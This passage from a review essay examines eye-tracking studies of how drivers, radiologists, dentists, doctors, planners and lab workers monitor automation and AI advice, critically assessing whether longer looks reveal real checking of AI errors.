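Braking after the sign is a mild failure, since people driving manually often do the same. The near-collisions are more worrying, because an attentive driver had time to stop. The gaze warnings could not have been expected to prevent all of them, because a car at 30 km/h travels 42 metres in 5 seconds. A driver who looked away just as he passed the sign could have covered most of the distance to the barrier before a single long glance triggered a warning.

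The gaze measures also can't explain why people reacted late, because the researchers counted a fixation anywhere on the windscreen as looking at the road and analysed gaze in the last drive only up to the failure. Some drivers may have been looking at the tablet. Others may have seen the barrier but waited for the car to brake, much as some participants in the spacecraft experiment saw contrary evidence but still followed the aid.

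Drivers who had experienced announced limits of the automation reacted faster to the failure, looked at the instrument cluster more and trusted the system less. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that encountering limits helps people monitor automation and adjust their trust to what it can do. That is plausible, but they ran the two groups as separate studies several months apart and did not assign people to them at random. The group with limits already reported less trust before the first drive, when they had not yet encountered any. Some of their extra looks at the instrument cluster may also have been responses to the takeover messages displayed there.

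Failures may raise monitoring only briefly. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, tested 40 people in a simulator with conditional automation, which lets drivers do other things as long as they take over when necessary. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and could watch YouTube videos on a tablet. They spent 42 per cent of the measured time looking at the tablet in good weather, and 27 per cent in a drive with heavy rain, slight swerves and a supposed financial penalty for poor driving.

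In a third drive, the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Ebinger and colleagues analysed monitoring minute by minute for 19 people who experienced these failures early in the drive. The drivers immediately watched the road more, as expected, but their monitoring then fell just as quickly instead of declining slowly, while trust took longer to recover. By the end of the drive, monitoring was not significantly different from the start.

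The drivers may have watched the road because the car was visibly swerving, and returned to their videos when the swerving stopped. Looking up after a swerve can help drivers take over, but it doesn't help them notice a failure that causes no swerve, such as the ignored speed limit in the experiment by Nkusi and colleagues.

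## Do AI marks on an image change where specialists search?

Many medical AI tools mark suspicious areas directly on the image. If the tool misses a lesion, nothing draws the specialist's attention to it, just as nothing warned the drivers studied by Nkusi and colleagues that their car would not respond to a speed limit sign. AI marks change where specialists look, but not always in the same way. In one experiment, radiologists looked at less of the breast with AI marks, and in another they looked at more of the lungs. Some specialists also miss many more lesions when the tool does not mark them. It is much less clear whether they stop searching or see the lesions and dismiss them.

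### Three ways to miss a lesion

Kundel and Nodine tracked the eyes of radiologists looking for nodules (small round growths) on chest X-rays and sorted the misses into three kinds. In a search error, the radiologist never fixates the nodule. In a recognition error, she fixates it briefly but doesn't register it. In a decision error, she looks at it long enough to recognise it but decides not to report it.

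*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives their criteria. A fixation counted if it fell within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, and a threshold of 600 milliseconds separated recognition errors from decision errors. About 30 per cent of the misses were search errors, 25 per cent recognition errors and 45 per cent decision errors.

The choice of remedy depends on whether the radiologist looked at the cancer she missed. If she never looked at it because an AI mark drew her eyes elsewhere, hiding the marks until she has finished her own search might help. If she looked at it but took the absence of a mark as a sign that it was harmless, the delay might not help, because she would still see the tool's result before deciding.

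The threshold of 600 milliseconds is disputed. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, a review of searches with several targets, points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single threshold may misclassify misses. A radiologist might recognise and dismiss an obvious calcification in 400 milliseconds, but still be trying to make out a faint mass after a second. The threshold would wrongly classify the missed calcification as a recognition error and the missed mass as a decision error.

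However, many misses are not close to the threshold. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of lung cancer detection, reports that radiologists fixated 65 per cent of missed nodules for more than a second. The missed nodules they fixated had an average dwell time of 3.1 seconds. By contrast, they made 50 to 80 per cent of their correct decisions to report nothing within the first second. A long look therefore suggests that something caught the radiologist's attention, but not that she recognised it.

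The distance criterion also affects the result. At a viewing distance of 70 centimetres, 2.8 degrees is 3.4 centimetres, so a radiologist can be counted as fixating a nodule while looking at something 3 centimetres away. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, describe an experiment in which chest X-rays appeared for 300 milliseconds, about the length of one fixation. Detection fell by half when the nodule was 5 degrees from where the person was looking. *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, a study of interruptions during CT reading, used 2.5 degrees for the area a person can take in at one fixation, instead of the 5 degrees common in research on flat images. A stricter criterion reclassifies some recognition and decision errors as search errors.

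The proportions of the three kinds of error also vary between tasks. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, a review of research on three-dimensional scans, reports relatively few decision errors in lung screening with CT and almost no search errors in a virtual fly-through of the colon. Kundel and Nodine found that 30 per cent of misses on chest X-rays were search errors, but a hospital can't assume that the same proportion applies to its own radiologists' misses.

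### More time on lesions, less of the breast covered

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) asked 12 breast screening radiologists with 4 to 32 years of experience to read screening mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. They read the mammograms with and without an AI tool that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

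| Measure | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Fixation time in the lesion region | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time to first fixation in the lesion region | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |

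The area under the curve improved clearly. This measure is the probability that a radiologist rates a random case with cancer as more suspicious than a random case without it. However, the changes in sensitivity (the share of cancers that radiologists caught) and specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) could have been due to chance.

The researchers counted everything within 2.5 degrees of a fixation as covered. The percentages depend heavily on that choice, but the comparison between conditions depends on it less. Wu and Wolfe argue that such comparisons are generally reliable unless people take in a larger area at a glance in one condition than in another.

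Gommers and colleagues conclude that radiologists searched more efficiently with AI, because they detected cancer more accurately while looking more at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. Experts tend to look at less of an image than novices do, so lower coverage is not necessarily a fault. But the radiologists neither finished sooner nor reached the lesions sooner. The extra second they spent on the lesion came from longer or repeated looks, perhaps to compare it with the AI's mark.

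A less favourable interpretation is that radiologists searched less where the tool had marked nothing. Overall accuracy can improve even if this makes them miss cancers. Suppose the tool marks 70 of the 75 cancers. Without it, a radiologist finds 58 of those 70 and 3 of the other 5, or 61 in total. With it, she finds 65 of the 70 but misses all 5 that the tool didn't mark, including the 3 she would have found without it. Her total still rises from 61 to 65, which is close to the average improvement in the experiment.

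In *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Gommers said that low AI scores probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move quickly through clearly normal cases, while high scores prompted a second, more careful look. She acknowledged that relying too much on wrong AI suggestions could lead to missed cancers, but thought the risk relatively low because AI can read mammograms as well as radiologists.

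A hospital would want both an AI tool and a radiologist because each can catch cancers the other misses. If each misses 15 per cent of cancers, but not the same ones, together they can catch most of what either misses alone. That benefit disappears if the radiologist searches carefully only where the tool has already found something.

The mix of cases could also have affected how the radiologists used the marks. Half the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in real screening. Most marks in screening would be false alarms, so radiologists might learn to spend less time on them. A low score would almost always be right, which would give them even more reason to feel reassured by it.

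### When the tool misses the cancer

To test whether radiologists search less where the tool has marked nothing, researchers need cancers that the tool misses. *Automation bias in action*, a conference abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), included such cases. Ten people who read mammograms for the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 cases without AI, then the same cases with an AI tool six weeks later. The tool missed cancers in 14 cases and raised false alarms in another 14, so it was wrong on nearly half the set.

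When readers used the AI, their median sensitivity for the 14 cancers it missed fell from 71 per cent to 39 per cent, or from about 10 cancers to 5 or 6. This is a large fall for experienced specialists, but the tool made far more errors than one in normal use should.

However, the readers did better on the tool's false alarms. Their specificity on those cases rose from 21 to 39 per cent, meaning they asked fewer healthy women to return for further tests despite the tool's marks. Readers therefore recalled fewer women in the second round on both kinds of case. If they had become more reluctant to recall anyone, sensitivity would have fallen and specificity would have risen without any influence from the AI.

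The abstract does not report results for the 26 cancers that the tool marked correctly. Those results would help distinguish these explanations, because a general reluctance should have lowered sensitivity on those cancers too, whereas reliance on the tool should have kept it high or raised it.

The changes in gaze were small. On cancers the tool missed, readers made 0.44 fixations a second with AI and 0.47 without it, or about one fewer every 30 seconds. On false alarms, their fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. Taib and colleagues conclude that incorrect AI prompts influence both performance and search, but these differences seem too small to explain why readers missed so many more cancers.

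The fixation rates are also surprisingly low. About one half-second fixation every two seconds would mean that readers fixated only a quarter of the time. In *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, Castner and colleagues found that dentists examining X-rays made about 2.2 fixations a second. Taib and colleagues may have counted only fixations in part of the image, but their abstract does not define the measure. Neither the rate nor the duration of fixations shows whether a reader looked at a cancer she missed, so the misses can't be divided into search, recognition and decision errors.

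### Boxes on chest X-rays

Radiologists looked at more of the image when it had computer-aided detection (CAD) marks in Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*. Three radiologists, with 11, 5 and 1 years of experience, read 180 chest X-rays, of which 120 showed a single nodule or mass. The researchers placed boxes on the X-rays to imitate an AI tool with a sensitivity and specificity of 80 per cent, and told the radiologists those figures.

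Boxes correctly marked 96 of the lesions. Another 12 lesions had no box, and 12 more were unmarked on X-rays that had a false box elsewhere. Of the 60 X-rays without a lesion, 12 had a false box.

When a box correctly marked the lesion, radiologists looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer in total. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the X-ray and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this as finding the lesion fast and verifying it thoroughly, and suggest the effect of AI prompts on search depends on the type of image and the task.

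The conflict with the mammography result may be partly due to differences in how the studies measured coverage. Gommers and colleagues counted the area around each fixation, while Matsumoto and colleagues counted every part of the lungs near the path of the gaze, including the stretches between fixations, when people take in very little. A radiologist who repeatedly compared the boxed area with the same spot in the other lung would move their gaze across much of the image without inspecting it.

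The order of the sessions is another problem, because all three radiologists read the X-rays with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later. By then they may have been more practised or more bored, and either could have made them quicker and less thorough. But practice can't explain why they found the lesions sooner with the boxes, since it should have made them faster in the later session.

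The main gaze analysis covered only the correctly boxed lesions, so the radiologists' diagnoses are more informative about the others. Each pair of figures in the table gives the session with boxes first and the session without them second. The counts are calculated from the paper's accuracy and sensitivity figures. The reading times and coverage are medians for the X-rays with correctly boxed lesions.

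| Radiologist | Correctly boxed lesions found (of 96) | Unboxed lesions found (of 24) | Reading time (seconds) | Lung coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 / 67 | 17 / 14 | 14.6 / 10.2 | 85.5% / 68.0% |
| 2 | 95 / 79 | 2 / 16 | 5.2 / 4.4 | 52.9% / 46.8% |
| 3 | 82 / 61 | 13 / 11 | 13.2 / 8.6 | 73.9% / 62.4% |

Of the 24 lesions that never had a box, Radiologist 2 found 16 in the session without boxes, but only 2 in the session where boxes marked other places on the same X-ray or on other X-rays. The other two radiologists found slightly more of the 24 in the session with boxes. With boxes, Radiologist 2's overall sensitivity was 81 per cent and specificity was 82 per cent. Someone who copied the boxes without looking at the lungs would have scored 80 per cent on both.

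Yet the boxes changed Radiologist 2's gaze in the same direction as everyone else's. On the correctly boxed lesions, this radiologist took longer and covered more of the lungs than without boxes, which looks like more careful checking. Speed alone would not have identified Radiologist 2 as the person following the boxes either. Taking less than half as long as the other two radiologists would have raised more suspicion, but Radiologist 2 was also the fastest in the session without boxes, and still found more lesions in that session than either colleague, though with more false alarms.

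### Marks that dentists switch on themselves

Castner and colleagues had 22 dentists each look for tooth decay on 20 X-rays. For a random half of these, the dentists could switch an AI overlay on and off. The software coloured decay and fillings on the X-ray and listed its findings in a side panel. On average, dentists first switched the overlay on after 44 per cent of their viewing time and left it on for about a quarter of the time. Castner and colleagues compare this to using the AI as a second reviewer.

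When AI was available, dentists spent a median of 5.5 seconds looking at the software's interface, compared with 2.3 seconds without it. They looked at the X-ray for 54 seconds with AI and 49 seconds without it, a difference that was not significant. Their gaze moved from the software's list of findings to the X-ray 912 times and back 896 times, or about five times in each direction per X-ray.

Some of those movements may be artefacts. To allow for tracking errors, the researchers widened the areas of interest by 3 degrees, or 3.7 centimetres on the screen. A fixation where two areas overlapped counted towards both, so some looks at the edge of the X-ray may also have counted as looks at the panel.

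*Impact of artificial intelligence on dentists' gaze during caries detection* (Arsiwala-Scheppach, Castner and colleagues, 2023) used the same recordings to analyse where on the X-ray the dentists looked. With AI, the median number of fixations on teeth with neither decay nor fillings fell from 32 to 25, while the median number on teeth with either rose from 138 to 163. The researchers call this more efficient viewing.

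But the additional fixations were mainly on teeth with fillings, where the median rose from 47 to 68. Teeth with decay, which the dentists were supposed to find, had a median of 17 fixations with or without AI. The fillings may have attracted attention because they stood out more, as the software coloured them in large blue patches and decay in smaller red ones. Other differences that the researchers cite as signs of efficiency, such as looking at decayed teeth sooner, were not statistically significant.

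Dentists with AI also searched slightly less systematically. Their gaze moved less often from one tooth to its neighbour and more often to the opposite jaw. They still found more decay with AI in the trial as a whole. One of the researchers co-founded the company that makes the software, though according to the paper the company had no role in the study.

A dentist who switches the marks on late has time to search the whole X-ray alone, but she may not do so. The dentists knew before they opened an X-ray whether AI would be available, so they may have skimmed the healthy teeth, expecting the software to catch anything they missed. Comparing their fixations before they switched on the marks with those from the same period on X-rays without AI would test this.

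### A highlight in the wrong place

None of these experiments with specialists shows clearly whether people stop searching outside a mark. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) tested this directly, though with students instead of professional inspectors. In each of two experiments, 30 people inspected pictures of a chocolate mould with 81 bars, at most one of which was faulty. A simulated AI first announced whether the chocolate was faulty or okay. In half of the AI-assisted trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the AI announced one.

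In 10 per cent of trials, the AI was right that the chocolate was faulty, but the box was on an intact bar. People then searched the rest of the mould less than when they received the same announcement without a box. In the second experiment, which used only cracks that were hard to see, the time they spent on the rest of the mould fell from 2.6 seconds to 1.6. They fixated the fault in 54 per cent of trials instead of 75 per cent, and their error rate rose from 29 per cent to 54 per cent.

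Most of the additional errors appear to be search errors. The share of trials in which people never fixated the fault rose by 21 percentage points, while errors rose by 25 points. In the first experiment, which included easier faults, both rose by about 10 points.

Blindly following the AI would have given these people the right answer, because the chocolate was faulty. Many apparently looked at the highlighted box, saw an intact bar and concluded that the AI had made a mistake. They had checked the AI's explanation, which was wrong even though its output was right. A gaze record showing them inspecting the highlighted area would have looked like evidence of careful checking.

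The boxes still improved performance overall, because most of them were correct. Across all trials in the second experiment, the error rate fell from 24 per cent without boxes to 12.5 per cent with them. When the AI correctly highlighted a fault, errors fell from 33 to 2 per cent.

When the AI missed a fault, people searched for about as long whether or not the system could show boxes, and they fixated on the fault in 68 or 69 per cent of trials, depending on the condition. This doesn't show that a missing mark is harmless, because in both conditions the AI had just reported that the chocolate was okay, and the gaze analysis did not include trials without AI.

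People also differed greatly in how long they kept searching after a misplaced highlight. Search times were spread over a continuous range, so the group did not divide into people who trusted the highlight and people who ignored it. Matsumoto and colleagues studied only three radiologists, so they could not have shown whether Radiologist 2 was an exception or one end of a similar range.

Müller and colleagues cite earlier research that suggests misplaced marks can mislead specialists too. In a mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, marks on healthy tissue in images that did contain cancer led readers to conclude that the patient was cancer-free. Alberdi's group later found that marks helped less able readers but made more able ones worse. When Krupinski and colleagues marked possible tumours with full circles instead of broken ones, people found more of the tumours inside the marked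 area and fewer of those outside it.

However, specialists may miss unmarked lesions for different reasons from the students. The students mainly had to find irregularities in the chocolate, because any irregularity was a fault. A radiologist also has to decide whether a shadow is a tumour, and Kundel and Nodine found that radiologists had fixated on about 70 per cent of the nodules they missed.

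Finding one lesion can also make a radiologist more likely to miss another. The review of searches with several targets describes an experiment by Samuel and colleagues in which radiologists had fixated about 90 per cent of the targets they missed, and recognition errors were more common with several targets than with one. If an AI mark on one lesion has the same effect, a radiologist may look at a second, unmarked lesion and still not report it.

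## Do reviewers look at explanations and generated text when the AI is wrong?

An AI mark on an image directs the specialist to one place, but reviewers of a recommended drug dose or a paragraph of instructions have to work out what to compare it with. People tend to look longer at an AI's output when it conflicts with what they already think, as it often does when the AI is wrong. There is much less evidence that they then study the explanation. Long looks also haven't reliably distinguished people who caught an error from people who missed it.

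### Unsafe doses in intensive care

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, tested 19 intensive-care doctors in a hospital simulation suite. The doctors had worked in intensive care for between two months and 14 years. The simulated patients had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. For each patient, the doctor could consult a mannequin, a vital signs monitor and a paper chart before choosing the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed an AI tool's recommended doses, and the doctor could keep or change the prescription.

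The researchers wrote the fictional tool's recommendations, making some safe and others unsafe, with extreme doses. Each recommendation appeared with four explanations: influential examples from the training data, the most important patient features, mortality figures, and a comparison of Q values, the scores some AI systems use to rank possible actions. The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses.

| Average number of fixations | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
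|---|---|---|
| Whole AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Explanations | 75 | 94 |

The difference was statistically significant for the whole screen but not for the explanations. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the doctors looked harder at unsafe advice but did not turn to the explanations for help in judging it.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. Fixations on the explanations rose by 25 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the screen as a whole. The published confidence intervals imply that the true change could be from about 4 fewer fixations to 42 more. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge they had too few doctors to settle the question.

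It is also unclear how many of the extra fixations on the screen were on the explanations. If 75 and 94 are averages per explanation, as the paper's wording suggests, the four explanations together received 76 of the 258 extra fixations. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the recommendation accounts for almost the whole difference. If they are totals for all four, the explanations received only 19 of the extra fixations.

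The fixation counts are surprisingly high. At a typical rate of about three fixations a second, 962 fixations would fill an average scenario of 5.4 minutes, yet the doctors spent part of that time examining the patient. The software may have split long fixations into short ones, though this matters less for comparing safe with unsafe advice. Hesitation can also distort that comparison, because a doctor who hesitates over a strange recommendation stands in front of the screen for longer, which raises her fixation count even if she divides her gaze in the usual way.

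### Looks that predicted neither influence nor usefulness

The number of fixations did not correlate clearly with how far the AI influenced a doctor's dose, for either drug or either kind of advice. Similarly, in Cao and Huang's block-structure experiment, the share of gaze on a suggestion explained very little of people's agreement with it. A doctor may look at a dose many times because she is considering it or because she finds it hard to believe.

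Gaze on the explanations did not correlate with how useful the doctors said they were, either. The training examples got the lowest rating, 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.2 for explanations in general. Yet they attracted 6.1 times as much gaze as expected from their size on the screen, the highest of the four, compared with 3.3 times for the chart of important features. The training examples contained more text, so the doctors probably needed longer to read them, whether or not they learned anything.

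The doctors' blink rates suggest that they may have looked at the AI's output less intently than at the clinical evidence. People blink less during demanding visual tasks, and the doctors blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI areas, compared with 12 while looking at the patient, chart and monitor. But people also tend to blink more in conversation, and the doctors had to discuss their prescriptions with a nurse, played by a researcher, which may explain some of the difference.

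A design flaw limits what the experiment can show about explanations. For a given patient, the explanations were the same whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe, so doctors could not use them to tell whether a recommendation was safe unless they noticed that the explanations fitted the dose badly. Doctors who ignored the explanations may therefore have been using their time sensibly.

A better test would use explanations that reveal the source of the error. Suppose a tool recommends too much noradrenaline because it has recorded a blood pressure of 80 as 50. An explanation that lists the wrong value would give the doctor a chance to notice the mistake, and researchers could check whether she looked from that value to the monitor.

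### Rejecting advice without looking back at the patient

The 19 doctors appear to belong to a larger group of 38 who worked through the same simulation, since the average fixation counts for the AI screen match to the nearest ten. Each doctor saw four safe and two unsafe recommendations. The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop the tool if it were about to give its recommended doses automatically. The doctors said they would stop it for 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones.

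After unsafe advice, the doctors did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin than after safe advice. They may have made little effort to find out what was wrong with the recommendation, or they may not have needed to look again, because they had examined all three sources and decided on a dose only minutes earlier. For example, a doctor who has just chosen 0.1 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute can reject a recommendation of ten times that dose without looking again.

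As with drug alerts, a gaze record that began only when the advice appeared would miss the doctors' earlier examination of the evidence. The doctors could also check by asking a colleague, which an eye tracker would not record as a look at the evidence. They wanted a senior or second opinion in 57 per cent of cases after unsafe advice and 36 per cent after safe advice.

Even so, the unsafe advice changed noradrenaline doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 for safe advice. Before the AI's advice appeared, the 19 doctors' doses had differed from the group's average by only about 0.04. The average change could reflect many doctors adjusting their doses slightly or a few adjusting them a lot. In at least one scenario, it seemed to come from doctors who also asked for a senior opinion, so a colleague might have caught the error.

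### People look longer when the AI disagrees with them

The unsafe doses were both wrong and surprising, so the experiment can't show which of these attracted the doctors' gaze. An online study without an eye tracker suggests that surprise matters. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants looked at a student's grades and background, made an initial prediction, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final prediction. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

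The analysis covered 283 participants. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which facts about the student had influenced it. These facts were shown as highlights in the data table, as a bar chart or as text. The researchers recorded the time between participants seeing the suggestion and making their final choice, which is an upper limit on how long they could have studied the explanation.

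People took less than five seconds in 45 per cent of cases. They took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. In the second round, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, asking participants to choose the incorrect answer that the AI had not suggested, and 87 per cent failed to do so.

This doesn't mean that 87 per cent ignored explanations in general. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice, and Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid it too well. Some participants may also have read it but refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. The result does show that people can miss the content of an explanation and still complete a task competently, because the participants' overall accuracy was similar to that of people who had done the task in a laboratory.

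If people spend less time on explanations when the AI agrees with them, they are least likely to investigate the errors they share with it. Suppose a doctor and an AI tool both underestimate how much noradrenaline a patient needs. The recommendation looks normal to her, so she has no reason to study the explanation, even if it would have revealed the mistake. The intensive-care experiment used extreme doses, so it provides little evidence about such cases.

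Spending longer on an explanation did not make people much better at judging the AI. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 48 per cent of the time if it was right and 34 per cent if it was wrong. People took about four times as long with a text explanation as with none, and the text multiplied their odds of switching by 6.5. Among people with no experience of AI, those who saw text switched 77 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 73 per cent when it was wrong.

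Final choices that took less than two seconds were correct 75 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for those that took more than 20 seconds. People probably spent longer on the harder cases. An auditor who flagged quick decisions as careless would have flagged the more accurate ones.

### When an explanation takes time away from the evidence

An explanation can also draw the reviewer's gaze away from the evidence. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a system that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse the day off because too many people are working. The 16 participants were 12 ward managers or assistant managers, who draw up such plans, and four nurses. They accepted or declined six suggestions with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without.

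| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of fixation time on suggestions and explanations | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Median share of fixation time on the shift plan | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Average fixation time on the shift plan | 124 s | 104 s |
| Average number of suggestions accepted (of 6) | 4.4 | 4.5 |

Both changes in the share of fixation time were statistically significant. In their results, Rollwagen and colleagues interpret them to mean that explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. In their discussion, they suggest that explanations replaced checking and merely reassured people.

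The first interpretation is plausible because a planner who sees only "day off on 7 March" has to search the plan for a reason. If she also sees "reduction of overstaffing", she can look directly at the number of staff on duty that day, so she makes the same check but spends less time on the plan.

The second interpretation is plausible because the phrase contains no evidence, so a planner who accepts it without looking at the staffing number is simply trusting the system. The unchanged acceptance rate fits either interpretation, since people could have accepted the same number of suggestions for good or bad reasons.

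The gaze data don't settle the matter either, because the whole shift plan was one area of interest. A look at the staffing number for 7 March counted the same as a look at any other part of the plan. The share of gaze on the plan can also fall simply because there is more text to read. Here, the average total time on the three areas stayed at about 162 seconds, so the extra reading seems to have replaced some of the time on the plan, but the changes in seconds were not statistically reliable. Planners still spent most of their time on the plan, so explanations can't have replaced checking altogether.

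A researcher could tell the two interpretations apart by including false explanations, such as one that cites overstaffing on a day when the ward is short of staff. If explanations only save planners from searching for information, planners should still catch the false ones. If explanations replace checking, planners should accept bad suggestions more often when they come with an explanation.

Rollwagen and colleagues report that three participants missed the explanations entirely. Each explanation shared an area of interest with its suggestion, so these participants' gaze on the suggestions would also have counted as gaze on the explanations. Other participants praised the explanations, and five said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice, but overall acceptance did not rise.

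Another part of the study shows that people can look at the right information and still misunderstand it. The system's forecasts of staffing needs included a shaded band that was wider on days when the forecast was less certain. When asked which days were most or least uncertain, many participants chose the peak or trough of the band instead of judging its width. Some did so even after reading a note on how to interpret the band.

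### An expert "verification loop" in search and rescue

In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (Oveisi and Manjunatha, 2026), 13 people played a computer game in which they searched rooms for victims whose health got worse with every step. Each person played three rounds. In two of them, pressing a key brought up written directions from a large language model (LLM) in a chat window and revealed the victims' health for five seconds.

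Players scored more points and rescued more victims per step with the LLM, but did not rescue significantly more victims in total. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the victims' health, since players lost 20 points for picking up a dead victim.

Players also looked less at the game and more at the chat. Oveisi and Manjunatha report that this change depended on expertise. In their account, novices relied passively on the LLM, while experts kept a "verification loop" in which they scanned the game and compared the advice with what they saw.

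The last column of the table shows whether the difference between experts and novices was still significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

| Measure | Change with the LLM for novices | Additional change for experts | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation time on the game | −0.184 | +0.114 | Yes |
| Fixation time on the chat | +0.092 | −0.045 | No |
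| Number of fixations (logarithm) | +0.248 | +0.815 | Yes |
| Number of saccades (logarithm) | +0.234 | +0.961 | Yes |

If the first two rows are shares of viewing time, as their size suggests, the LLM reduced gaze on the game by 18 percentage points for novices and 7 for experts. That supports the claim that experts kept looking at the game. But the results don't establish that novices turned to the chat more than experts did, because that difference was not significant.

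The fixation counts are weak evidence that experts scanned more actively with the LLM. If the researchers used natural logarithms, experts made nearly three times as many fixations per round with the LLM as without it. Their average fixation length barely changed, so their total fixation time must also have nearly tripled. A change in scanning style could hardly cause that in rounds of the same length. The tracker may have lost less data in the rounds with the LLM, or those rounds may have lasted longer, since a round ended after either 15 minutes or 1,000 moves.

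The word "expert" is also misleading, because Oveisi and Manjunatha grouped people by their scores on two attention tests, not by their experience of search and rescue or of AI. Everyone tracked moving objects in one test and searched for a letter T among similar shapes in the other. A clustering algorithm then divided the participants into two groups, which it would do even if scores varied continuously. With 13 participants, the smaller group had at most six members.

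The classification also overlaps with the game, because the victims were T-shaped and players had to tell them from similar decoys. People who were good at finding a T may have kept looking at the game because they could find the victims themselves. The higher-scoring group did not perform significantly better in the game, so there is no evidence that their way of looking helped them.

In a verification loop, a player would look from the advice to the relevant part of the game and back. Oveisi and Manjunatha extracted transitions between areas but did not report them. The transitions would be hard to interpret anyway, because players had to look at the game to follow the directions, whether or not they trusted them. The study also included no deliberately wrong advice, which Oveisi and Manjunatha leave to future work, so it can't show whether anyone in either group would have caught it.

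### Wrong instructions beside a correct manual

*Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Vienna, did include wrong advice. Its 18 participants mixed coloured liquids on a laboratory machine while wearing an augmented-reality headset, which overlaid text and graphics on their view of the room. One window showed answers from an LLM-based assistant, and another showed a manual that was always correct. In the first of three tasks, the assistant gave plausible but wrong instructions for 3 of the 16 steps. Participants did not know about the errors in advance.

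Eleven people followed at least one wrong instruction, and four followed all three. The headset recorded how long each person looked at the two windows.

| First task | Followed at least one error (11 people) | Followed none (7 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time looking at the manual | 333 s | 289 s |
| Average time looking at the assistant's window | 365 s | 291 s |
| Steps completed correctly | 69% | 94% |
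| Trust before the task (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Trust after the task (1 to 5) | 2.9 | 2.2 |

The people who followed wrong instructions looked at the correct manual longer, on average, than those who didn't, but the difference was not significant. The number of errors a person followed was not correlated with time spent looking at either window. With only 18 people, though, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.5 to reach significance.

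Total time on the manual is a poor measure of whether someone checked the three steps the assistant got wrong. At five seconds each, those checks would take 15 seconds out of about five minutes, and people also used the manual for the other 13 steps. Those who followed errors got about five steps wrong on average, and only about two of those came directly from the assistant's errors. The rest may have resulted from the first mistakes, or these people may have found the task harder, which would also explain why they looked longer at both windows.

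The relevant page of the manual also appeared next to the chat whenever the assistant answered, so people could have looked at it without meaning to check anything. Rejc counted people as over-relying even if they had compared an instruction with the manual before following it. Rejc doesn't report how often this happened, but such cases would resemble the spacecraft experiment, in which some people opened all the evidence against a diagnosis and still accepted it.

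Errors may have led people to use the manual more. In an earlier study for the same thesis, 18 people used the same set-up with an assistant that made no errors. In the first task, they looked at the manual for an average of 151 seconds and at the assistant's window for 224 seconds. In the study with errors, the averages were 316 and 336 seconds. The two studies took place months apart with different people, and the errors may have made the task take longer. If people did look at the manual more because of the errors, this did not reliably prevent them from following the errors.

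People who trusted the AI more looked more at the assistant and less at the manual, and Rejc concludes that they verified less. The correlations with trust were modest, at 0.29 for gaze on the assistant and −0.33 for gaze on the manual. The published p-values fit 54 independent observations, but there were only 18 people, who each did three tasks. Correlations of that size would not be significant with 18 independent observations. The clearest result was a correlation of 0.57 between trust and gaze on the assistant in the third task, when the assistant made no errors. People who trusted it may simply have preferred to get their instructions from it.

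People who followed more of the wrong instructions also trusted the AI more, but the researcher measured that trust after the task. Before the task, those who went on to follow some wrong instructions trusted the AI about as much as those who followed none. Trust then fell sharply among those who followed none and only slightly among the others. Plausibly, people who noticed the errors lost trust in the AI because of them. If so, catching errors lowered trust, and the result doesn't show that low trust made people check.

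### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

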